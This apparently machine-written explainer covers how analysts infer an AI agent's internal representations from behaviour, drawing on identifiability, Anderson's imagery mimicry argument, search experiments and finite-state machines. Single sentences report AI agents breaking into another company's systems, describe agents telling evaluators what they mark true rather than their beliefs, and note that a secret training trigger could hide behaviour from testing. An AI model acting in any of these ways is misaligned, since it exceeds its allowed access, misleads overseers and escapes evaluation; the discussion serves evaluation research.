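# Identifying an AI agent's internal representations from its behaviour

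## What it means to identify a representation from behaviour

Identifying an AI agent's internal representations from its behaviour means working out what the agent keeps track of internally from its actions alone. An agent here is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, and is now usually a neural network. Its behaviour is learned in training, so nobody specified which features of a scene it attends to, which quantities it estimates or how it predicts the world will respond to its actions. Psychologists and neuroscientists have worked on the same problem in people and animals for much longer. Many of the methods come from their work and involve proposing several precise models of how a choice is made, then testing which one best explains the recorded choices.

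The problem matters in practice for AI because outsiders can often query a model but not examine its internal activity. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that external evaluators frequently get only "black-box" access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this access usually depends on the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes developers' reluctance to grant access to concerns about trade secrets and privacy. It also describes how little access outsiders had after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on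 seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

Evaluators also want to know an agent's beliefs and goals so they can predict its behaviour in untested situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show why this is difficult with an imaginary medical AI. Two possible internal models of a disease agree on all the observations so far but favour different treatments when patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, raise a similar worry about honesty, since an agent that reports its beliefs can get the same feedback throughout training as one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. Failures are also ambiguous, because an agent that never reaches the goal in a grid maze may be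 heading for it sensibly with a mistaken map. This is one reason why *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the network's activity.

### Fitting a model to choices

A policy gives the probability of each action after each history. The history $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done before its choice $c_t$ on trial $t$, including its current observation. Behavioural data consist of these pairs of histories and choices. The analyst never sees the policy directly, only single draws from it. For example, an agent that goes left 70% of the time in some situation still goes either left or right on any one occasion.

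To fit a model, the analyst writes down a rule $m$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and asks how probable the recorded choices would be if that rule had produced them. This probability is the likelihood. It is a product over trials, and since products of many small numbers are awkward for computers, people work with its logarithm:

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(c_t \mid h_t, \theta, m)$$

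Fitting by maximum likelihood means searching for the $\theta$ that makes this sum as large as possible.

Wilson and Collins's (2019) tutorial for psychologists, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, uses the example of someone choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. In one of its models, the player keeps a value $Q$ for each machine. After each payout $r$, the value of the chosen machine moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r$, $Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$. The player then picks machine $k$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_k)$. This is the softmax rule, and a larger $\beta$ means the player chooses the machine with the higher value more consistently. Suppose both values start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 5. The player tries the left machine and wins 1, so its value rises to 0.1 and the probability of picking it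 again becomes 0.62. If the player does pick it again, that trial adds log 0.62, or about −0.47, to the sum of log probabilities. A model of random choice would have added log 0.5, about −0.69, so this trial slightly favours the learning model.

$Q$ is a latent variable, which the analyst computes from the fitted parameters and the history instead of observing it. The player may have nothing that corresponds to it, and another model in the same tutorial, the choice kernel, does without it. The choice kernel tracks only how often the player has picked each machine lately and tends to repeat frequent choices, something like a habit. When a player has settled on the better machine, their choices look much as either model would predict. Comparing likelihoods can show which of the two models the data support better, but it can't reveal a third that nobody wrote down. A model can also fit well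 and explain nothing. Wilson and Collins mention the extreme case of a model that fits perfectly because it has one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the player actually made.

### What a good fit entitles the analyst to claim

If a model fits an agent's past choices well and also predicts new ones, the most modest conclusion is that it approximates the agent's policy, meaning that it gives actions roughly the same probabilities as the agent does. How the agent arrives at those probabilities remains open. As Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*, a look-up table, which stores an output for each input and does no other processing, can reproduce any finite input-output function. Sometimes knowing the policy is enough. For example, a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups, depends only on its outputs,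 and Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries and computing power improved estimates of it more than access to the network's hidden layers did. But access to the hidden layers was decisive in another of their tests, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off a classifier's response to a different input as its real answer.

A claim about content goes further by specifying the information and distinctions that the agent must be using. If changing only an object's colour changes the agent's choice probabilities, then something inside the agent must differ between the two colours and affect the choice. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the same kind of reasoning about frogs. Some studies report that frogs hunt cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of worms just as they hunt worms, and the natural inference is that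 prey detection uses only features that the cutouts and the worms share. They acknowledge a gap in this inference, since a frog facing cardboard may use a different mechanism from the one it uses in a pond. The inference also doesn't show that frogs fail to represent other features, because a frog could register a worm's texture and use it for something other than hunting.

A claim about format, the form in which the network stores information, is the furthest from the data. The network might encode an object's colour in one unit or across thousands, and in an early layer or a late one. Research on frogs gives reason for pessimism about identifying format from behaviour alone. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a part of the frog's brain, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the hunting response. They still debate the format of what it encodes, and even the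 content, although they can study the brain directly.

### How much "represents" commits one to

Researchers use "represents" for claims of very different strength, which Baker and colleagues sort into three levels. In the loosest usage, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so heart rate represents excitement. A stricter usage also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or to be in a format that some later process could read, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in too tangled a form for a simple linear decoder (a weighted sum of the signals) to extract, so many researchers would not call them a representation of the object. The strictest usage requires the system to actually use the state. Researchers say that area MT of the monkey's brain represents the direction of motion partly because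 interfering with it changes the monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is moving.

Behavioural evidence bears directly on whether an agent uses information, since a difference in choices must have some cause inside the agent. But it helps little in finding where that cause is or how the network encodes it. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a variable from a network's activity, finds information at a definite place but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

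Yetman's account makes the division of labour clearer. It offers four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state $R$ to represent a feature $z$:

- $R$ carries information about $z$, in the technical sense that the two have mutual information above zero.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour towards $z$ that is robust, meaning that it survives small changes in the surroundings.
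- $R$ plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Behavioural tests mostly provide evidence of robustness. Yetman cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello move sequences with a quarter of the game tree missing, then tested it on ordinary games. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of memorised sequences could hardly have done. Yetman takes results like this as strong evidence against a look-up table, though not as proof of representation. The other conditions concern a particular state $R$, and behaviour alone can show at most that some state plays the role of $R$, not which one. The useful sense of "representation" for inference from behaviour is therefore an internal state that carries information about something and that the agent uses to produce its behaviour.

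### Identifiability

Statisticians have an exact way of asking whether data could settle a question. A model with parameters $\theta$ implies a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over the data. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, call the model identifiable when different values of $\theta$ always give different distributions, so that the map from parameters to distributions never sends two values to the same place. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, apply the idea to one parameter at a time: a parameter is identifiable if any two settings of the model that produce the same output agree on that parameter. The definition extends to any property $g$ of a model, such as whether it uses colour. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the hypothesis space, the set of candidate models that the analyst allows, and let $P_M$ be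 the behaviour that model $M$ produces. Then $g$ is identifiable if

$$P_M = P_{M'} \;\Rightarrow\; g(M) = g(M') \quad \text{for all } M, M' \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Two models with the same $P$ are behaviourally equivalent. Which properties are identifiable depends heavily on $\mathcal{H}$, the set of candidate models. If the analyst removes candidates from $\mathcal{H}$, more properties become identifiable without new observations.

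Data often determine a combination of quantities but not the individual quantities. Preston and colleagues give the example $\theta_1 \exp(\theta_2 x + \theta_3)$, which equals $\theta_1 e^{\theta_3} \exp(\theta_2 x)$. We can recover the product $\theta_1 e^{\theta_3}$, but no amount of data will separate $\theta_1$ from $\theta_3$. Similarly, the softmax rule gives the same choice probabilities if we add a constant to every $Q$, or if we double every $Q$ and halve $\beta$. An agent's values are therefore identifiable from its choices only up to a transformation, in this case a shift and a change of scale, like the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

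Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for a family of neural networks that includes GPT-style language models. Such a network turns each input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, holds a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output, and gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$. If the vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, two networks with exactly the same output probabilities on every input must satisfy $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$. Outputs therefore fix the vectors except for rotation, stretching and shearing. They can't determine which coordinate stands for colour, because $A$ can mix the coordinates freely. The match must also be exact, because Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can have output distributions that are arbitrarily close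 in KL divergence, a standard measure, while no linear map relates their vectors.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

An analyst may be unable to determine a parameter's value for two reasons. Structural non-identifiability would persist even with unlimited, noise-free data, as with $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ above. Practical non-identifiability comes from having too few observations or too noisy ones, and Wieland and colleagues define it as the kind that more measurements of the same type would resolve, by eventually giving the parameter a finite confidence interval. They tell the two apart by fixing the parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and plotting how good the best fit is. A completely flat line means that the other parameters can always compensate, so the problem is structural. In a practical case the curve has a definite best point, but on at least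 one side of it the fit never worsens enough to rule out the values there.

The slot-machine player shows how a parameter can be hard to identify in practice. Suppose the two values have settled at 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 10$, the player picks the worse machine about 2.5 times in 1,000 trials. With $\beta = 20$, it happens about once in 160,000. A thousand trials without a mistake therefore fit a $\beta$ of 20, 30 or 100 almost equally well, although enough trials would distinguish them.

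Structural failure needs a different remedy, which may be a different experiment. Identifiability always depends on the situations in which the analyst observes the agent, so a property that one set of trials cannot determine at all may be easy to identify from another.

### An agent that may use colour, shape or both

A small invented example makes this concrete. An agent repeatedly picks one of two objects. During its training the rewarded object was always red and round, and the other was always blue and square. The agent may have learned to go for red things, for round things, or for some mixture. Let $x_C$ be +1 if the red object is on the left, −1 if it is on the right and 0 if the colours match, and let $x_S$ record the position of the round object in the same way. A simple family of candidate models is

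$$p(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(w_C x_C + w_S x_S)\big)}$$

where $w_C$ and $w_S$ are the weights that the agent gives to colour and shape. An agent that ignores shape has $w_S = 0$.

On congruent trials, the agent chooses between a red ball and a blue cube, and both features favour the ball. Then $x_C = x_S$, so the choices depend only on the sum $w_C + w_S$. Agents with weights 4 and 0, 0 and 4, and 2 and 2 all pick the red ball 98% of the time, so no number of congruent trials can distinguish them. On conflict trials, the agent chooses between a red cube and a blue ball. Colour favours the cube and shape favours the ball, so the choices depend on the difference $w_C - w_S$.

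Conflict trials show which cue wins when two disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, about image classifiers tested on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. The losing cue may still be present inside the network. In the invented example, an agent with weights of 6 for colour and 2 for shape follows colour on 98% of conflict trials, which looks like indifference to shape. But when offered two red objects, one round and one square, it picks the round one 88% of the time.

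In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained real agents of this type. The agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, apparently following colour. When it was green, many preferred the line, apparently following shape, while others still chose the gem, although only the random seed differed between their training runs. The better explanation is that the agents that chose the green line had learned to find their goal through the green channel of the image, rather than by colour or shape as a person would describe them. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so such an agent would detect a green line just as it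 had detected the yellow one. The fit is not perfect, since on a plain black background an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. But an analyst who considered only "colour" and "shape" would have concluded that many of these agents followed shape.

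## Questions about representation that behaviour cannot settle

More trials, or better chosen ones, can help an analyst decide whether an agent follows colour or shape. No trial would help with some other questions, and it is useful to identify these questions before collecting data. Psychologists encountered this problem in the 1970s, during a dispute about mental imagery.

Both sides agreed that people have mental images but disagreed about how the mind stores them. One side thought a person imagining a lamp on a table holds something like a picture, a spatial array of light and dark. The other thought the mind holds propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as *on(lamp, table)*, and uses the same format for things it has read or heard. Experiments on rotation seemed to favour pictures. When people judged whether one object was a rotated copy of another, the time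 they took increased with the angle between the two, often linearly, as though they were turning a picture in their heads.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle whether mental images are pictures or propositions, though he had earlier sided with propositions. Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz, who favoured pictures, had objected that a propositional system should find a half-turn easy, since it could swap left with right and top with bottom. Anderson replied that a computer program holding a picture can also jump straight to a half-turn, as easily as it can turn the picture by one degree. Neither format predicts a gradual turn without a further assumption about the process, and either side can make that assumption.

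Kosslyn also found that people take longer to check a detail of an object if they have imagined the object small. A picture theorist can explain this by supposing that images have limited resolution, and a propositional theorist by supposing that people call up fewer propositions about a small object. Anderson thought the two assumptions equally arbitrary.

### Anderson's argument

A representation produces no behaviour by itself, because something has to create it and something has to read it. Anderson therefore divides a theory $M$ into a set $I$ of possible internal states and three kinds of process. Encoding, $E$, turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal state. Transformation, $T$, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, $D$, turns an internal state into a response. With a single transformation, the response is

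$$R = D(T(E(S))).$$

Now take a different set of states, $I^*$, and a recoding $f$ that pairs every state in $I$ with its own state in $I^*$. No two states share a partner, so the inverse $f^{-1}$ recovers the original state. A rival theory $M^*$ then has the processes

$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1},$$

where $\circ$ means applying the function on the right first. $T^*$ undoes the recoding, does what $T$ does, and recodes the result. If we put the three together, each $f^{-1}$ cancels the $f$ before it:

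$$D^*(T^*(E^*(S))) = D(f^{-1}(f(T(f^{-1}(f(E(S))))))) = D(T(E(S))).$$

The two theories give the same response to every stimulus. This remains true with more transformations, because the same cancellation happens between each step and the next. So if the hypothesis space contains both theories, we cannot identify the format of the internal states from behaviour.

Anderson requires "preservation of internal distinctions", meaning that the mimicking theory must keep every distinction the original makes, so that a computable $f^{-1}$ can turn $E^*(S)$ back into $E(S)$. The inverse must be computable because a process that no mechanism could carry out would be useless as a psychological theory. Anderson regards the condition as mild and assumes, as most people in the dispute did, that a complete set of propositions can capture everything in a picture.

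An example that Anderson takes from Kosslyn and Pomerantz shows how the condition can fail. It compares a map of some cities with a chart of the distances between them. Rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged, so many maps share one chart, and the chart doesn't record which way is north. An agent that stores the map can imitate one that stores only the chart by ignoring north, but the agent with the chart cannot imitate the one with the map when someone asks which of two cities lies further north.

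Matching the original's response times requires a further assumption. The rival goes through one state for each state of the original, in the same order, so its times will match if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the original. But taken literally, $T^*$ performs three operations where $T$ performs one, so Anderson assumes that the rival carries out its operations faster. Anderson concedes that knowledge of the brain might rule out such a speed-up, but psychologists did not have that knowledge.

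### Rotating a letter

Anderson uses an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard to show that the rival model need not be unwieldy. Participants saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture model, the internal state is a grid of ones and zeros that marks the filled squares, so $E$ copies the display. $T$ turns the grid through a small angle, and the model repeats this until the letter is upright. $D$ then compares the grid with a stored upright letter and returns "yes" if the match is close enough.

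The propositional model describes an R as five straight lines and a half-circle. Some propositions give the length of each line, the points where the lines meet and the angles between them. Others give the direction of each point from a central point, where the stem meets the middle bar. In an upright R, the top of the stem is at 90° from this centre, the far end of the bar at 0° and the foot of the stem at 270°.

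Here $f$ is the procedure that reads a grid and writes out the propositions. Under the general recipe, $T^*$ would redraw the letter as a grid, rotate the grid and parse it into lines again. Since a rotation changes only the directions of the lines, not their lengths or joins, the model can get the same result by adding a few degrees to each direction. If both models turn the letter by 10° per step and each step takes 25 milliseconds, both need 150 milliseconds for a letter tilted by 60° and 300 for one tilted by 120°. $D^*$ then compares the final directions with the stored ones. It can detect a mirror-image R because the end of the letter's bar lies at 180° instead of 0°.

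As Anderson says, the example depends on clean displays with only a few kinds of line. If the parser ignored a smudge that the grid recorded, two grids that differed only in the smudge would get the same propositions, and $f$ would have no inverse. A picture theorist could then test for memory of smudges. A propositional theorist could respond by adding propositions about smudges, and the two models would again predict the same behaviour.

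### Is the rival a different theory?

If every state and step of $M^*$ corresponds to one in $M$, perhaps $M^*$ is only $M$ under another name. Anderson anticipates this reaction and largely agrees that there was never much to argue about. Whether that is right depends on what "picture" means. If it means only that the internal state carries certain information and changes in small steps, the propositional theorist is making the same claim. But it could also mean that neighbouring cells in the brain stand for neighbouring points in the scene. That could be false even if every behavioural prediction came out right, so the two claims differ even though behaviour can't distinguish them.

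Although Zenon Pylyshyn was a leading critic of picture theories, he rejected Anderson's conclusion in 1979. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, restates the objection. Suppose two theories give the same response times, but one predicts them from an equation and the other from the number of operations performed. Psychologists would prefer the second, and Pylyshyn thinks they would be right. He calls theories weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, even by different mechanisms, and strongly equivalent if they also reach those outputs in the same way.

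This is a good argument against a rival that takes its response times from a formula, but Anderson's rival performs one operation for each operation in the original, so counting operations cannot separate the two. To get further, the analyst would have to know which operations are basic for the system, which is part of what Pylyshyn calls its functional architecture. If we knew that the mind could change a stored angle by any amount in one step, a propositional model that changed it 10° at a time would look contrived. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes the general point that when rival programs produce the same behaviour, any evidence for choosing between them has to be indirect evidence about the states between input and output.

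Inferring a system's architecture from its behaviour is risky. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, illustrates this with an imaginary box that emits long and short pulses. Pairs of short pulses usually come before single short ones, except after two long-short pairs. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern reflects the spelling rule "i before e except after c", so studying the box's circuits would not explain it. Pylyshyn suspects that many imagery experiments are similar. People asked to imagine an event may take time over it because they know that the real event would take time. He suggests checking whether the effect changes with people's beliefs, because the architecture, by definition, would not. The same caution applies to a trained AI agent, since a regularity in its choices may come from the environment it learned in rather than the format of its memory.

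*Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) disputes the theorem's relevance instead. It attributes five fallacies to Anderson, one of which is the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. This assumption is sometimes false, as with the map and the chart, so the theorem doesn't cover every dispute about representation. But it does cover any pair of theories for which someone can produce the function, and Anderson had produced one for the letters. The paper also argues that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively, and that analog models of imagery, which represent quantities by continuous variation, seem to be an example. That is plausible if something limits the processes, but much less so if a theorist may choose them freely.

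Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In the original paper, Anderson had already replied to one version of their complaint, that picture theories predicted the results while propositional theories had to be revised afterwards. Anderson says that the predictions came from a representation together with a process, so their success supports the pair, since the same representation with another process would have led to different predictions. That seems right, although a theorist who committed to a pair in advance still deserves more credit than one who adjusted the process to fit the results.

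### Limits on speed and memory

The mimicry argument is weakest where it sets no limit on how fast the rival can compute. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Simon calls two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other, and computationally equivalent if the same information can also be extracted from each with about the same amount of computation.

Simon's example is a rectangle, twice as wide as it is high, with a vertical line cutting it into two squares and a diagonal joining opposite corners. The problem is to determine whether the two lines cross inside the rectangle. A system that stores the description as propositions can prove a theorem in plane geometry. A system that stores coordinates can solve the equations of the two lines. With a height of 1, these are $x = 1$ and $y = 1 - x/2$, and the lines meet halfway up. A system with a drawing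 can inspect it to see whether the lines cross. The three representations contain the same information. Anderson's function $f$ guarantees only this informational equivalence, and most people still find the drawing by far the easiest to use.

In an extreme case, the difference in the computation required would be impossible to hide. Suppose one agent stores a pair of prime numbers and another stores only their product. Every whole number has a unique factorisation, so the recoding has a computable inverse and the theorem applies. Both agents see two 500-digit primes and are asked for the smaller one a minute later. The first agent can read out the answer, but the second must factor a number of about 1,000 digits, which no known method can do on ordinary computers in any practical time. The agents would behave identically with unlimited time, but this one question would distinguish them if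 they had to answer within a few seconds.

Memory limits can also help distinguish between rival hypotheses. A map of 1,000 cities needs 2,000 coordinates, while a full chart of the distances between them needs 499,500 entries. An analyst who knew that an agent could store only 10,000 numbers could rule out the full chart, but not the possibility that the agent stores a few distances and works out the rest.

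Absolute speed is less useful, because a theorist can always propose faster hardware. Simon allows for this with a looser equivalence, in which one system may take a fixed multiple of the other's time on every problem. A better test is how the time grows as problems get larger, since a fixed multiple can't turn exponential growth into linear growth. The result still depends on the range of problems tested. Anderson points out that a system with many processors may leave some idle on easy problems and use them on harder ones, so it doesn't slow down until they are all busy.

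Limits of this kind often help little with neural networks. Many networks perform the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given size, so the time they take does not show how difficult the problem is. Some recodings also add no arithmetic or storage when the model runs. In the language models that Nielsen and colleagues analysed, for example, the mixing of internal coordinates can be built into the output vectors beforehand.

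### Evidence from outside behaviour

Anderson thought that other criteria might still decide between such rival theories. Parsimony could perhaps show whether the mind uses one code or two, though not what kind of code each is. If visual and verbal information obey the same laws, a single code is the simpler explanation. Some of Cooper's results suggested that the laws differ, because complexity did not seem to slow people down when they matched shapes but did when they matched verbal material. A single-code theory could account for this difference only by assuming that the mind has powerful parallel processing but does not use it for words.

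Efficiency and parsimony support opposite conclusions. Anderson observes that programmers had added arrays and strings to the computer language LISP, which originally had only lists, because forcing every kind of information into lists made programs slow. By analogy, a well-designed mind would have several specialised codes. Anderson found this argument compelling but acknowledged that parsimony favoured a single code, and this conflict gives little reason to trust either criterion as a guide.

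Anderson thought only physiological evidence could be decisive, but what existed in 1978 was too indirect. Damage to the right side of the brain tends to impair spatial tasks, and some theorists took this as support for pictures. But the right side might store propositions about space, or it might contain procedures for spatial tasks and no special store. More than two decades later, Pylyshyn reported that many researchers believed brain imaging had settled the debate in favour of pictures, but he argued that it had not. An analyst with full access to an artificial network is much better placed because they can read every internal value exactly, although networks that behave alike can still differ inside.

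Pylyshyn also doubted that this indeterminacy was a special problem, because any finite set of data fits many theories in every science, and scientists still manage to choose. *Rules and Representations* compares the claim of indeterminacy to that of a crank who says nobody can tell whether the earth is round or flat. The comparison is unfair to Anderson. In ordinary underdetermination, some rival theory might fit the data so far, but the next experiment may well refute it. Anderson shows how to build a rival and proves that any future behavioural result that counts against it would also count against the original.

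In other respects Anderson's claim is the more modest of the two. It concerns only behaviour, and it rules out only one kind of question, leaving the rest of the modelling work unchanged. As Anderson notes, a model with many equivalents can still be wrong, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes all its equivalents.

### Serial and parallel search

Some cases of mimicry hold only for a particular experiment. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few items and then say whether a test item was among them. Each extra item added about 40 milliseconds to the average response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test item with the memorised ones serially, finishing one comparison before starting the next. In parallel processing, all the comparisons would run at once.

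The conclusion rested on a prediction about parallel search. Suppose comparison times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 milliseconds, and extra items don't slow the comparisons down. To answer "no", a person must wait for the slowest comparison. The average wait is 40 milliseconds for one item, 60 for two, 73 for three and 83 for four. Each added item increases the wait by less than the one before, a flattening that Sternberg's data didn't show.

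This reasoning left out parallel search with limited capacity, which Townsend (1990) describes in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. A simple version reproduces the serial predictions exactly. A serial searcher that completes comparisons at rate $v$ takes $n/v$ on average to search $n$ items. Suppose a parallel searcher divides the same total rate equally among the unfinished comparisons. With $n$ unfinished, each proceeds at rate $v/n$, so the first completion arrives at rate $v$. The searcher then shares its capacity among the remaining $n-1$, and the next completion again arrives at rate $v$. Each wait has the same distribution as one serial comparison. The distribution of total times is therefore the same for both searchers, for any number of items, and asking people to search longer lists would never distinguish them.

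Some psychologists responded by calling the search serial because that description was simpler. Townsend objects that people soon forget this is only a convention, and that a question important enough to report on should be tested. Townsend also points out that response times that rise in a straight line as items are added show little more than limited capacity, while response times that stay flat can be strong evidence of parallel processing.

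Better experiments vary how hard each item is instead of how many items there are. Suppose a person must finish two items, A and B. Each takes 100 milliseconds at full speed, or 150 if the experimenter makes it harder, perhaps by blurring it. The interaction contrast is the extra time caused by blurring A when B is also blurred, minus the extra time caused by blurring A when B is clear. Without random variation, the predictions in milliseconds are as follows.

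| Process | Both clear | One blurred | Both blurred | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| Parallel, independent | 100 | 150 | 150 | −50 |
| Parallel, shared capacity | 200 | 250 | 300 | 0 |

In a serial process the delays add up. In an independent parallel process, blurring A adds no delay if the person is already waiting for B, so the contrast is negative. Townsend and colleagues proved that this holds for all independent parallel processes in which every item must finish. The experiment therefore distinguishes serial processing from a large class of parallel alternatives without relying on how times grow with the number of items.

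The process that shares capacity still looks serial. To exclude it, the analyst has to assume selective influence, which means that each manipulation changes the processing time of only one item. Shared capacity violates this assumption because blurring A also delays B. A blurred B finishes after 250 milliseconds when A is clear, but after 300 when A is blurred, because A takes up shared capacity for longer. The analyst can't tell from total response times when B finished, so the assumption needs support from other evidence.

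Researchers now often compare whole distributions of response times as well as averages. *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* used this method to study how people see groups of elements that are close together or similar in contrast. It found no interaction in the averages or anywhere in the distributions. This result fits a serial process that can stop after one item, whereas every parallel model considered predicts some interaction. But an experiment with too few trials could also miss an interaction, and Townsend raises the same concern about statistical power in earlier studies that reported none.

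### Checking a question before trying to answer it

In cases like these, an analyst can check on paper whether behaviour could distinguish two hypotheses. The first step is to write each hypothesis as a complete model, with its encoding, transformations and decoding, and look for a recoding that turns one into the other. The next is to work out whether the recoded model would lose any behavioural ability, such as telling two stimuli apart or answering before a deadline. If it would, an experiment can test for that loss. Otherwise, the analyst can either drop the question or add an assumption under which the recoding would cause such a loss.

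Whether an agent uses colour passes easily, because no recoding of its internal states will make an agent that ignores colour prefer red objects.

An agent that returns to places where it has found food might store each place as east–west and north–south coordinates, or as a distance and direction from a landmark. Simple trigonometry converts either format into the other. If the agent's memory is exact and the conversion takes no noticeable time, both formats predict the same behaviour, so the analyst cannot tell which one the agent uses, however many journeys they record.

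Behaviour can help distinguish stored coordinates from stored directions if we assume that memory adds independent random errors to each stored number, with the same typical size for every place. An agent that stores coordinates with errors of 0.2 metres will miss the food by similar amounts in all directions, however far the food is from the landmark. An agent that stores directions with errors of 5° will miss sideways by about 0.17 metres when the food is 2 metres from the landmark, and by about 0.87 metres when it is 10 metres away. The pattern of misses therefore favours one format over the other. But a theorist who rejects the assumption can explain the second pattern with stored coordinates too, by supposing that their errors grow with distance and are larger sideways. The conclusion about format is only as good as the reasons for believing that the errors are independent and constant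 in size. Mathematicians have proved that some stronger assumptions about errors determine the internal state almost completely.

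## Assumptions under which behaviour fixes the internal state

Anderson could always build a rival theory because nothing in the imagery dispute limited the internal states and processes a theorist could propose. If the analyst allows only one kind of system, many of those rivals are ruled out. Sometimes those left differ only in trivial ways, such as the names of their states. Mathematicians have proved several results of this sort, each under assumptions that may be false for a trained network.

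### Machines with finitely many states

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its state determines its action, and each new observation either changes the state or leaves it the same, according to a fixed rule. For example, an agent might see a red or a blue light at each step and then turn left or right.

In 1956 Edward Moore studied experiments in which someone chooses an unknown machine's inputs and records its outputs. He proved that after any finite experiment, there are other machines that would have produced the same record but would behave differently in some later test. This is true even if the experimenter can test many copies of the machine. For example, an agent that has responded sensibly to 1,000 lights might turn left at every light from then on, since a machine with enough states can count to 1,000. Fields (2012) points out in *Bell’s Theorem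 from Moore’s Theorem* that finite observations can therefore put a lower bound on the number of states but not an upper bound.

If the analyst can assume that the agent has at most $n$ states, a finite experiment is enough to determine how it will always behave. Suppose two machines with at most $n$ states each behave differently on some sequence of lights. We can group their states, at most $2n$ in total, by the action they produce, then split any group whose members move to different groups after the same light, and repeat until no group splits. Each round takes one more light into account. There are at least two groups at the start and never more than $2n$, so the splitting ends within $2n-2$ rounds. States that are still together will never behave differently, so the two machines must differ within the first $2n-2$ lights.

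For an agent with at most four states, this means trying all 64 sequences of six lights and resetting the agent after each one. For an agent with at most 20 states, it means trying about 275 billion sequences of 38 lights. Choosing the sequences carefully often makes far fewer enough, but not always. An agent could work like a combination lock, doing something unusual only after one particular sequence of 20 lights, with any wrong colour preventing that behaviour until the next reset. Such an agent needs only 22 states, but the analyst might have to try about a million sequences to find the right one. Someone could create the same difficulty on purpose by training an agent to respond to a secret trigger.

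### The smallest machine

Knowing how an agent will always behave still doesn't determine its states. The agent in this table counts red lights in cycles of four.

| State | Action | Next state after red | Next state after blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | left | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 3 |

An agent with four states, numbered 0 to 3, turns left in states 0 and 2 and right in states 1 and 3. Each red light moves it to the next state, with 3 leading back to 0, and blue lights change nothing. No sequence of lights can distinguish 0 from 2, or 1 from 3, so the agent behaves exactly like a two-state machine that tracks only whether the number of red lights is even or odd. Knowing that the agent has exactly four states wouldn't be enough to identify what they track, because a different four-state machine could behave the same way while tracking even or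 odd together with the colour of the last light.

The same histories are equivalent in all these machines, meaning that the agent will behave the same way after either one, whatever lights follow. One red light is equivalent to three, for example, but not to two. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that if there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories, the smallest machine with this behaviour has exactly one state for each group. Any other machine of that size with the same behaviour differs only in the names of its states. So an analyst who can assume that an agent is as small as possible can recover everything about its states except their names.

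Part of this conclusion needs no assumption about size. Since a difference in behaviour must have a cause inside the agent, histories that are not equivalent must leave it in different states. Any agent that behaves like the one in the table, including a network with a billion parameters, must therefore distinguish even from odd. The same reasoning applies when the state only sets the probability of each action, although the analyst then has to estimate those probabilities. Behaviour can thus establish that an agent makes certain distinctions, but concluding that it makes no others, and so doesn't count to four, requires assuming that the machine is minimal.

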